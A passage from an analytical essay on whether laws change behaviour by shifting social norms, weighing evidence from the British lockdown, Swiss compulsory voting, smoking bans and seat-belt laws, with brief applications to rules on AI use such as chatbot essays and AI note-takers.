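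Two features of the experiment limit what it implies about real laws. First, the instructions used neutral words, calling the fine a "deduction" and the pot a "group account", so the imposed rule carried no moral message. A real law that describes an act as wrong might have more effect. Second, in a group of three, the other two votes reveal the attitudes of everyone else in the group, while a national referendum reveals much less about the particular people a voter works or studies with.

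### Beliefs about other people during the British lockdown

The British lockdown of 2020 was an imposed rule with light enforcement, and it changed people's beliefs about others within days. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, announced it on the evening of 23 March, a day after saying he wanted people to be able to enjoy the parks. A large international survey happened to be under way. In *How laws affect the perception of norms*, Galbiati, Henry and colleagues (2021) used about 99,000 responses, collected from up to 58 countries between 20 and 30 March, to compare British answers before and after the announcement with answers elsewhere on the same days.

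The survey asked people whether they thought others in their country supported particular measures. After the announcement, perceived support in Britain rose relative to the other countries by about 14 percentage points for a curfew, 13 for closing shops, 7 for avoiding gatherings and 3 for not shaking hands. The results were similar when the researchers compared only 22 and 24 March, and when they excluded every country that had changed its policy during the period.

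This is a direct measurement of an injunctive norm, and it fits McAdams's theory well. Before the lockdown, British people underestimated each other's support for the measures, except on handshakes, where their estimates were nearly right and the announcement made little difference. Galbiati and colleagues found that people's own views changed little, and concluded that the law had mainly corrected mistaken beliefs about other people's views. The curfew results fit this conclusion less well, because perceived support rose by 14 points but the gap between perceived and actual support closed by only about 4. That would suggest that actual support rose too, unless the discrepancy arises because the two figures were weighted differently.

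People also changed their behaviour, with time spent in parks falling by 29 percentage points relative to earlier in the year, according to Google's data on people's movements. The police issued fewer than 16,000 fines in three months, compared with more than a million in France, and the fine was only 60 pounds. These facts alone do not show that people stayed at home because of the norm, although Bénabou and Tirole come close to that conclusion when they write that the fall in mobility was associated with the shift in beliefs rather than with the weakly enforced policies.

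The lockdown is strong evidence that a law can change what people believe about others, but not that this change in belief kept them out of the parks. Galbiati and colleagues state that their data cannot directly measure the relationship between mobility and norms, and they offer only tentative results on people's stated intention to stay at home. People had other reasons to stay in. Shops had closed, and the prime minister's order for the whole country to stay indoors gave people reason to think that the disease was dangerous. They may also have feared fines, since they could not have known on 24 March how few the police would issue by June.

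### Turnout after Swiss cantons dropped a tiny fine

The Swiss study of compulsory voting, by contrast, found a clear change in behaviour but did not measure beliefs. Its working-paper version, *Is there an expressive function of Law?* (Funk, 2004), covers national parliamentary elections from 1951 to 1999. Five of the 26 cantons had fined non-voters, mostly less than a dollar, and four of them later dropped both the fine and the duty to vote. After controlling for population, age, education, unemployment and nationwide trends, Funk found that abolishing compulsory voting reduced turnout by 6 to 10 percentage points on average.

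The effect varied widely between cantons. Turnout fell by between 5 and nearly 20 per cent in three cantons, but there was no significant effect in Zurich. The fall was largest where turnout had been highest before abolition. This could mean that the duty mattered most where most people respected it, but a pattern across four cantons is weak evidence. In Zurich, turnout had already been dropping unusually fast before abolition, so the decline may have led to abolition.

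Funk argues that the money was not the reason. Many cantons introduced postal voting, which spared people a trip to the polling station. That saved them much more than a dollar's worth of trouble, yet turnout did not rise significantly. If postal voting made so little difference, losing a one-dollar fine should hardly have affected people either.

However, postal voting also changed who could see a person vote. Neighbours can't tell whether someone who stays at home on election day has posted a ballot or hasn't voted. In the esteem model, postal voting makes complying easier but also less visible, and these changes push turnout in opposite directions. The flat result could therefore hide a real response to the greater ease of voting. This would weaken Funk's argument against the fine, though the flat result would then be hard to explain unless people cared somewhat about what their neighbours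 think.

The fine may have worked as a reminder to vote as well as a price. In the early years a district police officer came to the door to collect it, and later the canton sent a yearly bill or added the fine to the tax demand. Because the study did not survey what citizens thought of non-voters, it supports an expressive effect much better than a norm effect.

### When people learn the wrong thing, or nothing

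A rule can change people's beliefs about others only if they know the rule exists, and often they don't. Roy cites a German study from 2008 in which less than half of the population knew of a workplace harassment policy passed two years earlier. When people are unsure what the law is, they often guess from what those around them do. In India, women were less likely to think that the law punished a given act of domestic violence if violence was more common in their own homes and communities. They were learning about the law from norms, which is the reverse of what the theory describes. Roy concludes that a law can inform people about others only if they know the law better than they know what others do and think.

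A rule must also show people the views of those whose opinions matter to them. A legislature may reflect the opinion of the whole country, but an employee cares more about what colleagues think, and a student about what classmates think. India banned dowries, payments to the groom's family, in the 1960s, and Roy judges that the ban has done little to change the custom in six decades. By contrast, a South Korean law that limited gifts to officials and teachers to 50,000 won, about 45 dollars, reduced spending on gifts fairly quickly. Roy attributes this to South Koreans expecting one another to follow the law, which let them give up an expensive custom without offending anyone.

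Finally, people need to trust whoever wrote the rule. Research that Roy cites found that gun purchases in some American states rose alongside news reports about restrictive gun laws. Buyers may have been stocking up before guns became harder to get, but they evidently did not take the law as a reason to want fewer guns. Trust also depends on what the rule's author would have withheld. Bénabou and Tirole show that even a well-meaning authority will publish good news about people's behaviour and withhold bad news, so citizens who understand this will treat silence as a bad sign.

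### Rules from a legislature, a company and a group of firms

A law passed by an elected legislature meets these conditions fairly well. The press reports it, legislators need votes, and many people with different information took part in the decision, so it is reasonable evidence of what the country thinks and some evidence of danger. It is weaker evidence about a small group. If a national law banned passing off a chatbot's essay as one's own, a student could infer that voters dislike the practice, which the student probably knew already, but not whether classmates do it.

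Companies can also learn from a rule what the government cares about, which has little to do with either approval or harm. In March 2022, China began requiring companies to give its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, details of their recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what users see next. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, interprets this as expressive law in McAdams's sense. Many of the requested details were optional, multiple-choice or limited to 500 characters, which is too little for the government to learn how an algorithm works or to manage it directly. But companies had just been through a crackdown in which the six largest lost more than 1.1 trillion dollars in market value, and they were unsure what the government would punish next. According to CSET, they learned the government's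 priorities from the rules, and this can change how companies behave even without meaningful enforcement.

CSET offers this as a possible function of the rules and does not measure whether any company changed its algorithm. If companies did respond, they did so out of fear, because the rules showed them where the next punishment might fall. The content of the rules could have this effect without any fine under the rules themselves, but only because the government can punish companies by other means, so it would be a mistake to count it as a norm effect. CSET also suggests that the rules may have signalled the government's attention to public opinion, since 72 per cent of young people in China wanted tighter regulation of the technology industry. That is closer to the attitudinal theory, but again there is no evidence that companies responded to it.

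A company's rules are much poorer evidence of what other people think. OpenAI forbids academic dishonesty, but it does not need students' votes, and few students are likely to have read the policy. Those who have can learn that OpenAI objects to cheating, or wants to be seen to object, but they learn nothing about their classmates' views. The rules could still be informative about danger, because a company may know more than anyone else about how people misuse its product. A warning is more credible when the company gives up money by blocking a profitable use it considers dangerous. Forbidding a use in the terms of use while continuing to sell it costs the company almost nothing, so it is weaker evidence of danger.

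The firms that have to follow the White House accord helped write it. They share an interest in avoiding stricter laws, so their six signatures are weaker evidence of danger than the jury theorem would suggest for six independent judgements that the precautions are necessary. The companies themselves may learn more from the accord. Like Tyran and Feld's students, each is deciding whether to make a sacrifice that is worthwhile only if the others make it too, and each has seen the others accept the rule. But the students voted in secret and had little reason to pretend, whereas the companies signed in public, at the White House. Each company knows that a rival with no intention of keeping its promises would also have had good reason to sign.

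## How bystanders enforce smoking bans

Learning that others disapprove of an act matters more when one of them might say so. Smoking bans are the usual example, because inspectors can visit only a few bars on any night, while people who dislike smoke are already there. If those people enforce the ban, it could work with hardly any officials.

As in Cooter's airport example, the process starts with a no-smoking sign that emboldens non-smokers to complain. A traveller who wants a stranger to put out a cigarette can then point to a rule instead of asking for a favour. Robert Kagan and Jerome Skolnick gave a similar account in their 1993 chapter *Banning Smoking: Compliance without Enforcement*, which DePianto (2014) cites in *Sticky Compliance*. Cooter adds that non-smokers may become more aggressive as smoking gets rarer, so each smoker who stops makes it harder for the rest to continue.

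Complaining can also start an argument, and the fear of one keeps many people quiet. McAdams's *Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (2000) models the encounter as a game in which each person wants to get their way but both want to avoid an argument. Each cell lists the non-smoker's payoff first and the smoker's second.

| | Smoker yields | Smoker insists |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker yields | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
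| Non-smoker insists | 2, 0 | −2, −2 |

If a non-smoker thinks the smoker will yield with probability p, insisting is worth 2p − 2(1 − p) on average and yielding is worth p, so insisting is better only if p is above two-thirds. When half of smokers yield, a non-smoker can expect 0 from insisting and 0.5 from yielding. When 80 per cent of smokers yield, the non-smoker can expect 1.2 from insisting and 0.8 from yielding. Smokers face the same calculation in reverse, so the situation is stable if smokers always yield or if non-smokers always do.

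This makes it hard for a sign to change anything by itself. If every smoker stood firm on Monday, non-smokers have little reason to expect them to back down when the sign appears on Tuesday. McAdams argues that the sign may still work because it is a public statement of how people will behave. Whether that outweighs everyone's memory of how people used to behave is, for McAdams, an empirical question.

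The sign also affects where people sit. Suppose an airport waiting area has 100 seats and 50 passengers, 10 of whom smoke, and the airport labels the 25 seats furthest from the gate as no-smoking. Non-smokers go there to sit with other non-smokers, while smokers have no reason to walk further. The area may then be free of smoke even though no one is smoking less. This compliance is fragile, because smokers would still light up there if the other seats were full. But people who see a smoke-free area may start to expect smokers to give way to non-smokers there. The few non-smokers who would always argue rather than put up with smoke will also be sitting there, which gives smokers another reason to stay away.

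The model assumes that both people dread an altercation. In the University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?*, McAdams acknowledges that the theory does not work for people who are happy to get into a shouting match.

### Visible smoke, present victims and owners with something to lose

Smoking bans are unusually well suited to enforcement by bystanders. Smoke is easy to see and smell, so bystanders don't have to investigate. It also reaches them, which gives them a motive to object and a good answer to anyone who says it is none of their business.

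Officials can often fine the venue, which also helps. Suppose inspectors detect one illegal cigarette in 10,000. A customer who smokes ten a year in a bar has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting caught that year. If the bar's customers together smoke 100 a night for 300 nights a year, the owner should expect inspectors to detect about three violations a year. Boston's ban carried a fine of 200 dollars for the first violation and 700 for the second, according to DePianto. The owner therefore has good reason to remove the ashtrays and support customers who complain, even if no individual smoker worries about inspectors.

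Some of what looks like bystander enforcement is therefore ordinary deterrence that works through the owner. If a bartender speaks up only because of the fine, a smoker who stops when asked is responding indirectly to the expected sanction.

### An unenforced ban in a German bistro

In *Aspirational Laws in Action*, Depoorter and Tontrup (2023) studied what happens when the owner doesn't enforce a smoking ban. They ran a field experiment in a bistro in Lower Saxony, soon after Germany introduced its bans. Staff strictly enforced the ban in the main room. In a second room of similar size, state law allowed smoking if a sign on the door designated it as a smoking area. Without the sign, smoking there was illegal, but staff still provided ashtrays and never asked anyone to stop.

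Over three weekends, the researchers allowed smoking in the second room on one Friday, one Saturday and one Sunday, and banned it on another Friday, Saturday and Sunday. On the remaining three days they observed the main room for comparison. They collected 244 observations, each of a group of guests with no smokers. A hidden device counted particles in the air of the second room.

| | Second room, smoking illegal but tolerated | Second room, smoking legal | Main room, ban enforced |
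|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | 76 | 81 | 87 |
| Particles per cubic centimetre | 32,117 | 40,230 | About 4,000 |
| Average stay | 53.9 minutes | 66.1 minutes | 69.3 minutes |
| Average spending per person | €6.79 | €10.15 | €9.67 |

The air in the second room contained about a fifth fewer particles when smoking was illegal. About 71 per cent of the non-smoking groups encountered a smoker on those days, compared with 90 per cent when smoking was legal. This suggests the ban reduced smoking somewhat even though nobody enforced it. The bistro had expected some smokers to hold back because they felt obliged to, but the exit interviews did not cover smokers' reasons, so they may equally have feared a fine or a complaint.

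More surprisingly, the non-smokers left 12 minutes earlier and spent about a third less when smoking was illegal, even though there was less smoke. They had chosen the smoky room even though the smoke-free one always had space. They rated their sensitivity to smoke at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7, and almost all of them had expected others to smoke. The ban also didn't change how important they considered legal protection from smoke, which they rated on a similar scale at 2.57 when the ban applied and 2.64 when it didn't. Depoorter and Tontrup conclude that people can resent the violation of a right even if they don't care about what that right protects.

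Guests seemed to mind illegal smoking only when it violated their own rights. Smokers who had not lit up spent about the same amount whether smoking was legal or not. In the main room, 90 per cent of guests knew about the illegal smoking next door and were not bothered by it. On days when smoking was illegal, non-smokers in the second room stayed for about 52 minutes if they encountered a smoker and about 59 minutes if they did not. Longer stays give people more chance of meeting a smoker, so this comparison may understate the effect of meeting one.

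However, guests who met no illegal smoker still left nearly eight minutes earlier than guests who sat among legal smokers. No one had infringed their rights, so that cannot explain why they left earlier, but a difference between the days could. Each condition covered only three days, and people who visit on the same day share the weather and the atmosphere. Treating 76 groups as independent observations therefore makes the result look more certain than it is. The pattern was similar on all three weekends, which is reassuring, but it came from a single bistro whose guests were unusually tolerant of smoke.

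The experiment only partly supports the idea that bystanders enforce smoking bans, because the researchers never saw a non-smoker frown, cough or comment at someone smoking illegally. Non-smokers could easily move to the other room, and they could tell that the staff would not support them. They left instead, which cost the bistro money. The managers began to enforce the ban in the second room after the researchers shared their findings. Customers can thus put pressure on an owner without confronting smokers, although this owner acted only after researchers had measured the loss.

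### When American smokers stopped

Smoking bans often achieved high compliance quickly. DePianto reports that in Los Angeles County the smoking rate fell from 55 per cent to under 25 per cent in freestanding bars, and from 7.8 to 1.5 per cent in bars combined with restaurants. In New York, the share of hospitality workers exposed to second-hand smoke fell from 91 to 14 per cent within a year, mostly in the first three months. The fines were small, and officials had far more venues than they could inspect.

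DePianto nevertheless doubts that bystanders started the change. New York State adopted its ban on 26 March 2003 and began enforcing it on 24 July, and compliance jumped only when enforcement began. The same thing happened in Boston, where the gap between adoption and enforcement was about five months, and in California's bars, where it was three years. DePianto argues that if smokers had been responding to the news that most people disapproved, they would have begun to comply when the laws passed. Since nobody knew in advance how strictly officials would enforce the bans, fear of fines is a simpler explanation.

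This is good evidence against the idea that passing a law is enough to make people stop because it reveals public opinion. It is weaker evidence against bystander enforcement, because customers cannot point to a ban that has not taken effect. A bartender could have told a New Yorker who complained in May that smoking was legal until July. The threat of fines and customers' standing to object began on the same day, so we can't tell from the timing which of them mattered.

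After the first few months, it became widely known in several places that officials rarely punished violations, and newspapers called the bans toothless, yet compliance generally held. DePianto suggests that people value clean air more once they have it, much as people often demand more to sell a mug they own than they would have paid for it. Between 1998 and 2002, the share of California bar owners and staff who preferred a smoke-free workplace tripled. Owners may also have found that the bans hurt business less than they had expected.

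A preference for clean air and relief about profits are not norm effects, because neither depends on what other people think. But continued compliance also fits the bystander account, since a smoker is more conspicuous in a bar where nobody else smokes. Philip Cook, an economist at Duke University, writes that social pressure from non-smokers produces much of the compliance with clean-air rules, but that these rules need some enforcement at least initially.

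### How far opinion had moved before the bans

Most New Yorkers already supported the state's smoking ban before it took effect. According to the CDC fact sheet *Smoke-Free Policies Receive High Levels of Public Support and Compliance* (2008), support was 64 per cent shortly beforehand and 80 per cent two years later. It rose from 74 to 86 per cent among non-smokers and from 25 to 37 per cent among smokers. DW's *Much of Europe Bans Smoking; Germany Keeps Puffing Away* (2006) reported that 70 per cent of people in Britain welcomed a public ban in a survey from late 2005, shortly before Parliament voted for one. The proportion of British adults who smoked had already halved in three decades.

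The bans therefore drew on existing disapproval, and support grew further once people had lived with them. Support also grew among Irish bar workers. In a survey, three-quarters agreed before the ban that it would make bars more comfortable and was needed to protect workers' health, and more than 90 per cent agreed afterwards.

Many New York smokers evidently complied with a ban they did not favour, since nearly two-thirds of the city's smokers still did not support it after two years. The air in bars also cleared too suddenly for gradual changes in opinion to explain it. This points to outside pressure from bartenders, other customers or the possibility of a fine, though these surveys cannot separate the three. A ban can therefore succeed without persuading most of the people it restricts, provided that enough other people support it.

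### Why many Germans kept smoking

Germany had visible smoke and plenty of non-smokers, yet many people ignored the new state bans, as James (2008) reported in *Germans Find Innovative Ways to Beat Smoking Ban*. Depoorter and Tontrup cite a press report from that year that more than 60 per cent of establishments had broken the law, and they note that inspections were rare. In Berlin, where the ban began on 1 January 2008, a student told the New Zealand Herald that it "doesn't really matter until July", presumably because fines would start then. If so, Berlin provides the comparison missing from the American evidence, a ban that was in force before anyone faced a penalty. Some cafes there let customers smoke despite the ban. This is only an anecdote, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a sign and some annoyed non-smokers are enough to make people comply.

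German non-smokers may also have been less annoyed. When *Der Spiegel* ran a story in 2006 about new efforts to ban public smoking, many non-smoking readers wrote in to object, according to Reuters' *Smoking ban meets resistance in "tolerant" Germany* (2006). One said he did not want to lose the relaxed company of smokers. People who write to magazines are not a representative sample, but in a later survey of 1,005 Germans, reported in The Local's *Survey: Germans positive about new smoking ban* (2008), 59 per cent of non-smokers reported good experiences with the ban and 11 per cent bad ones. Still, people can like a ban without being willing to confront a smoker over it, and they will probably keep quiet if they expect a hostile answer. A smoker in a Berlin tavern told a reporter, in a story published by LAist, that the "health mafia should mind their own business".

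The rules were also confusing. In early 2011, researchers visited 2,939 bars and restaurants in ten state capitals for the German Cancer Research Center's *Ineffectiveness of the smoking bans in Germany's Restaurants and Bars* (2011). In the nine capitals whose states allowed exemptions, only one bar in five was smoke-free. Many of the others were within the law, because most states allowed smoking in a bar if it had a single room of no more than 75 square metres and served no food prepared on site. A customer who wanted to object would therefore have needed to know the floor area. Among the bars that allowed smoking, 13 per cent had more than one room, 11 per cent served food prepared on site and at least 9 per cent were too big.

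In Munich, where a general ban had applied since August 2010, the researchers saw smoking in only 17 per cent of bars, which usually claimed to be holding a private function. The simpler rule may explain the difference. But Bavarians had also approved their ban in a referendum, and Tyran and Feld's experiment suggests that a vote can raise compliance by changing what people expect of one another.

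The Netherlands may have had similar trouble. A reader commenting on Crooked Timber's *Smoking bans and public norms* (2009) described a backlash and civil disobedience there, and said the government seemed ready to exempt bars without employees. The post itself argued that the old norms must have been fragile where bans had succeeded, since no state had enough officials to impose such a change, but offered only anecdotes as evidence.

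### What bystanders would need to enforce an AI rule

Bystanders could enforce some AI rules, as they do smoking bans. Suppose a company forbids staff to bring AI note-takers, which record and summarise conversations, into video meetings. Everyone on the call can see the note-taker in the participant list, it is recording their own words, and the host can remove it. Objecting is easy, and the person who brought the note-taker can expect someone to do it.

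A student who generates an essay alone in a bedroom has no such audience. Friends may find out, but they resemble the guests in the bistro's main room, who knew about the illegal smoking next door but did not mind because it did not affect them. Friends might feel more entitled to object if the teacher graded on a curve, because each machine-written essay would then lower their own marks, though any who had also cheated would have a reason to stay silent. They would also need to be sure that the student had broken the rule. If the school allows chatbots for brainstorming but not for drafting, a classmate who sees one open on a laptop cannot tell which the student is doing, and has no more basis for objecting than a drinker in Düsseldorf who has to guess the size of the bar.

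## Seat-belt laws with and without police enforcement

A driver who doesn't wear a seat belt bothers hardly anyone else on the road, so bystanders do little to enforce belt laws and the job falls mostly to the police. In American states with a primary law, officers may stop a car just because someone in it is unbelted. In states with a secondary law, they may write a ticket for this only after stopping the car for another reason, such as speeding. The National Safety Council, a nonprofit, counts 36 states with primary laws and 13 with secondary laws. New Hampshire has no belt law for adults. Since both kinds of law forbid the same act, comparing them gives some idea of how much of a law's effect depends on policing.

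### What police powers add

Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), analysed belt use across the United States from 1983 to 1997, when every state except New Hampshire passed a belt law. Because states acted in different years, they could control for nationwide trends and lasting differences between states. They estimated that a secondary law raised belt use by about 11 percentage points on average, and a primary law by about 22. Switching from a secondary to a primary law raised it by about 13 points. The data come from roadside counts by state governments, which had a reason to exaggerate because federal money depended on the results, but a separate telephone survey gave similar estimates.

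A law that police can enforce only after stopping a driver for something else therefore has about half the effect of one they can enforce freely. That half shouldn't simply be credited to norms, because someone who speeds without a belt under the weaker law still risks two tickets instead of one. Drivers may also buckle up because the law has convinced them of the danger or because they think they should obey it. Fear of the police may not explain all of the other half either. A legislature that lets officers stop cars for a missing belt is treating the offence as more serious, and some drivers may respond to that.

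Some states began with a period in which police could only give warnings, which makes it possible to examine the effect of the fine itself. *Strategies to Increase Seat Belt Use* (Nichols, Tippetts and colleagues, 2010) summarises a study of early belt laws by Campbell, Stewart and Campbell (1987). Primary laws raised belt use by about 38 percentage points when a fine was in force from the start, but by only 23 when it wasn't. Secondary laws also raised it by about 23 points, with or without a penalty in force.

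About three-fifths of a primary law's initial effect thus appeared before anyone could be fined. This is some of the best evidence that belt laws affect behavior through more than the threat of fines. But drivers may not have known that police were only giving warnings, and those who did had reason to get into the habit before fines began. Being pulled over is also unpleasant, even without a ticket.

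Evidence is mixed on whether larger fines increase belt use. Cohen and Einav found no significant effect. In a report for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Nichols and colleagues found that raising a fine from $25 to $60 was associated with a rise in belt use of nearly 4 percentage points between 1997 and 2008. They estimated that moving from secondary to primary enforcement added 10 to 12 points. NHTSA later warned in its guidance that higher penalties may have little effect without enforcement, publicity and support from the courts.

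The expected penalty alone can't easily explain a response to such a small increase in the fine. If a driver has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a ticket on each unbelted trip, an extra 35 dollars raises the expected cost of the trip by about a third of a cent. Drivers may greatly overestimate the chance of a ticket, or they may take a larger fine as a sign that going unbelted is more dangerous, as in Bénabou and Tirole's model. States that raised their fines may also have stepped up policing, but the researchers judged their enforcement data too unreliable to estimate the effect of policing.

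Telling people about the danger had achieved little before the laws. Many Americans remembered a 1968 campaign called Buckle Up for Safety, but only about 11 per cent of drivers in 19 cities wore belts in 1979, according to Nichols and colleagues. The figure was still only 14 per cent in 1983, after several years of further outreach. New York passed the first state law in 1984, and by 1990 belt use in the same cities was almost 50 per cent. A law may convince people of the danger better than an advertisement does, but information about danger probably explains only a modest part of such a large rise.

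Four states repealed their first belt laws within two years of passing them, and later passed new ones. Cohen and Einav report that belt use fell drastically after repeal and rose again as soon as the laws returned. Any habits or norms the first laws had created in that short time were evidently too weak to survive repeal. But the fall doesn't prove that drivers had been afraid of tickets, because the repeal may have led them to conclude that their neighbours didn't care about belts.

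### Why counting tickets doesn't measure fear

One way to isolate the effect of a law's message is to compare places where police write similar numbers of tickets. Maggie Wittlin's *Buckling Under Pressure* (2011) used this approach to test the expressive effect of American seat-belt laws. After controlling for citations and convictions, Wittlin found that the laws still had an effect. The study also found signs that a publicised law in one state raised belt use in others.

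The remaining effect is evidence that belt laws change behavior beyond what ticketing explains. But controlling for the number of tickets doesn't control for drivers' fear of getting one, because drivers, like Berkeley's dog owners, respond to the risk they perceive. When a state passes a primary law and the news reports that police can now stop anyone not wearing a belt, drivers may become more cautious before police write any extra tickets.

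Tickets can even become rarer because drivers are more afraid of getting one. Suppose 1,000 drivers pass a police checkpoint, and officers ticket the 100 who are unbelted. Word gets around, and when the checkpoint returns a week later, only 10 drivers are unbelted and get tickets. A researcher who used tickets to measure enforcement would conclude that policing had become lighter, and would have to attribute the increase in belt use to something else.

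Surveys suggest that many drivers overestimated their risk of getting a ticket. In 2003, 46 per cent told NHTSA that they would probably get one if they drove for six months without a belt. Nichols and colleagues report that during national enforcement campaigns between 2003 and 2008, police in places with middling belt use wrote about 22 tickets per 10,000 residents. About 16 per cent of people in front seats there were unbelted, so police wrote roughly one ticket for every 74 unbelted people. Police also write tickets outside these campaigns, and someone who never wears a belt runs a higher risk than someone who occasionally forgets. But police would have had to write many times more tickets to make one likely within six months.

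People who think a ticket is more likely tend to report wearing their seat belts more. *Relationship between perceived risk being ticketed and self reported seat belt use* found this in groups with low belt use, such as young men, and in groups with high use, such as people with high incomes. This fits the idea that fear of a ticket changes behaviour, although people who approve of belt laws might also be more likely to believe that police enforce them.

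The spillover between states is better evidence against fear of tickets as the explanation, because police can't ticket drivers at home for breaking another state's law. Some drivers cross the border or are confused about which rules apply, and others may expect their own legislature to pass a similar law, but these people are unlikely to account for a large response. Even if fear played no part, the spillover could come from drivers learning about the danger as easily as from a change in norms.

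### A police campaign in British Columbia

British Columbia, Canada, made seat belts compulsory in November 1977. According to Watson (1986), in *The Effectiveness of Increased Police Enforcement as a General Deterrent*, 33 per cent of drivers wore belts just before the law took effect and 72 per cent immediately after. By March 1981, the figure had dropped to 52 per cent. Watson attributes the decline to drivers realising how rarely the police caught anyone.

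If so, fear explains much of the initial jump. The law's message hadn't changed, and drivers in 1978 could see that most others were wearing belts, which should have helped keep a new norm going. The 19 points that remained in 1981 could reflect norms, habit, respect for the law or a belief that belts save lives. Some of that increase might also have happened without a law.

Watson's experiment took place in a town where police had been writing few seat-belt tickets. For two weeks, newspaper and radio advertisements warned residents about fines, deliberately giving less attention to safety. Police then cracked down for two weeks, and in the first week they charged thirty times as many people as before the campaign. Observers checked belts in cars stopped at an intersection, leaving out anyone who seemed to be buckling up on the approach. Each figure in the table comes from 399 drivers. The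 control town was far enough away that its residents were unlikely to come across the campaign.

| | Drivers wearing belts, test town | Drivers wearing belts, control town |
|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | 44.6% | 60.9% |
| After two weeks of warnings | 62.7% | |
| After two weeks of intensive policing | 74.4% | |
| Ten weeks later | 71.4% | 56.6% |

The campaign cut the share of unbelted drivers from 55.4 to 25.6 per cent. The fine hadn't changed, so Watson attributes the drop to greater awareness of the risk. Belt use among drivers aged 16 to 24 rose from 31.7 to 68.5 per cent, even though young drivers are often thought to be careless about risk.

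Belt use rose by 18 points during the advertisements, before the crackdown, and by another 12 during the policing. A few officers started early, and a national television campaign about belts ran at the same time, so the advertisements may not account for all of the first 18 points. In a study that controls for tickets, this early rise could be mistaken for an expressive effect, because the number of tickets had barely risen even though the advertisements had told people to expect them.

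Belt use stayed high for ten weeks after the campaign. Drivers might have formed a habit or felt pressure from others who now wore belts. They might also have still been afraid of being ticketed, since police were writing more tickets than before the campaign. Ten weeks is short compared with the three years over which compliance had declined across the province. Belt use fell by about 4 points in the control town, where police had been reassigned and enforcement had slackened, but a change that small could easily be due to chance.

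Nichols and colleagues report a similar pattern among American states. They cite a 2008 study by Hedlund and others, who found that states with high belt use issued about twice as many belt tickets per person during a national campaign as states with low use. The low-use states spent about 40 per cent more per person on advertising. People in the high-use states were also more likely to think they would be ticketed for not wearing a belt. Advertising may therefore work only when people have some reason to believe the threat, as in Watson's town, where the police followed up within two weeks.

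### Illinois and Yugoslavia

A threat of punishment can also make people appear to comply when they don't. In *Cultural Context and the Impact of Traffic Safety Legislation*, Hayden (1989) compared how people received the seat-belt laws that Illinois and Yugoslavia both began applying in 1985.

Drivers in Illinois had little to fear from the state's seat-belt law. The fine was at most 25 dollars, and police announced that they would not ticket anyone for not wearing a belt unless there was another offence. Opponents said the law violated personal freedom, and four ticketed people took their cases to the state's supreme court and lost.

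In Yugoslavia the fine was worth about 75 dollars, and police stopped drivers and front-seat passengers who had no strap across their shoulder. Nobody challenged the law in court, and Hayden heard no public opposition. Most drivers draped the strap over themselves without fastening it. Taxi drivers made sure Hayden at least appeared to be wearing a seat belt.

Draping a belt takes about as much effort as buckling it, so inconvenience can't explain this behaviour. Hayden's explanation is that Americans had more respect for the law as an institution. They challenged the belt law in court because they took it seriously, and many obeyed it for the same reason. Yugoslavs saw the law as a practical problem of avoiding the police. On this account, Illinois drivers complied partly out of deference to the law rather than because of a norm effect.

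Hayden's anecdotes also point to a norm against wearing belts. Yugoslav drivers told Hayden that belts were unnecessary there, and Hayden learned to apologise for wearing one so as not to insult the driver's skill. The police could make people look belted from outside the car, but they couldn't change what the driver thought of a passenger who buckled up. Schools that rely on software to detect machine-written essays face a similar problem, because students can learn to fool the software instead of doing their own writing.

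This comparison is suggestive at best. Hayden relied on personal observation, mostly in Serbia, and made no systematic counts. Compliance was also low in Illinois, where only 36 per cent of people in front seats wore belts immediately after the law took effect, according to Cohen and Einav's figures. Americans had also largely accepted that belts were useful, whereas Yugoslavs hadn't, so the two laws required different amounts of change. The contrast still shows that strict policing is not enough when people can satisfy the police without fulfilling the law's purpose.

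### Dividing up the rise in Illinois

Illinois later switched to primary enforcement, which lets police stop drivers solely for not wearing a seat belt. The rise in seat-belt use after the original law can therefore be separated from the rise after the switch. The table combines Cohen and Einav's figures with NHTSA figures for 2002 and 2003.

| Period | Belt use | Increase | Share of the total increase |
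|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary law takes effect in 1985 | 16% to 36% | 20 points | 31% |
| Secondary law remains in place until 2002 | 36% to 74% | 38 points | 59% |
| Primary enforcement begins in 2003 | 74% to 80% | 6 points | 9% |

Active policing explains little of the first 20 points, since the police had said they would not go looking for unbelted drivers. Some people may not have heard this, and others may have worried about a second ticket if caught speeding. The rest of the increase could come from norms, respect for the law or a belief that belts prevent injuries. Part of the increase may have had nothing to do with the law, since Cohen and Einav's average for secondary laws, after removing nationwide trends, is only 11 points. If Illinois was typical, almost half of its early rise would have happened without the law.

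Nobody can confidently say how much each cause contributed to the 38-point rise in belt use between 1985 and 2002. The type of law didn't change, so primary enforcement can't be the reason. Norms may have shifted as belts became common and children grew up wearing them, and the 1985 law may have started this process. But belt use can rise a long way without a law requiring it. In New Hampshire, where adults could legally go unbelted throughout, it rose from 56 per cent in 1998 to 78 per cent in 2024. National publicity and police campaigns also intensified in the 1990s.

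The last 6 points of the increase in Illinois are the part most likely to be an effect of enforcement. They are fewer than the 10 to 12 that Nichols and colleagues estimated for a typical switch from a secondary to a primary law, perhaps because only 26 per cent of people were still unbelted. The gap between states with primary and secondary laws has also narrowed as belt use has risen. NHTSA put it at 14 points in 2007, while later figures from the agency, quoted in the National Sheriffs' Association's *Traffic Safety*, imply about 6. The new police powers may not account for all 6 points in Illinois, because the first nationwide Click It or Ticket campaign, which combined advertising with a crackdown, took place in the same year.

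On these figures, a cautious estimate would credit the two laws with 17 points, 11 from the first and 6 from the second. If the 6 points came entirely from enforcement, norms could account for most of the 17 only if they produced more than 8.5 of the other 11. Respect for the law, new knowledge of danger and fear of a ticket would then together explain less than a quarter of the first law's effect. The case for norms would be stronger if the 1985 law also caused much of the later rise by making belts normal, but the counts of belted drivers can't establish this because nobody asked the drivers what they thought of one another.

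## What the drinking age changes: access or norms

Many teenagers drink despite the drinking age, and people who favour other imperfectly enforced age limits often cite it as a precedent. Abby McCloskey, a columnist for Bloomberg Opinion, does so in *Social media age bans aren't perfect. So what?* (2026), written after a study found that Australia's ban had not reduced teenagers' use of social media. McCloskey compares such a ban to the age limit on beer, which some parents buy for their children's parties anyway. McCloskey sees the limit as a warning label and a "line in the sand" that helps undecided parents set their own rules.

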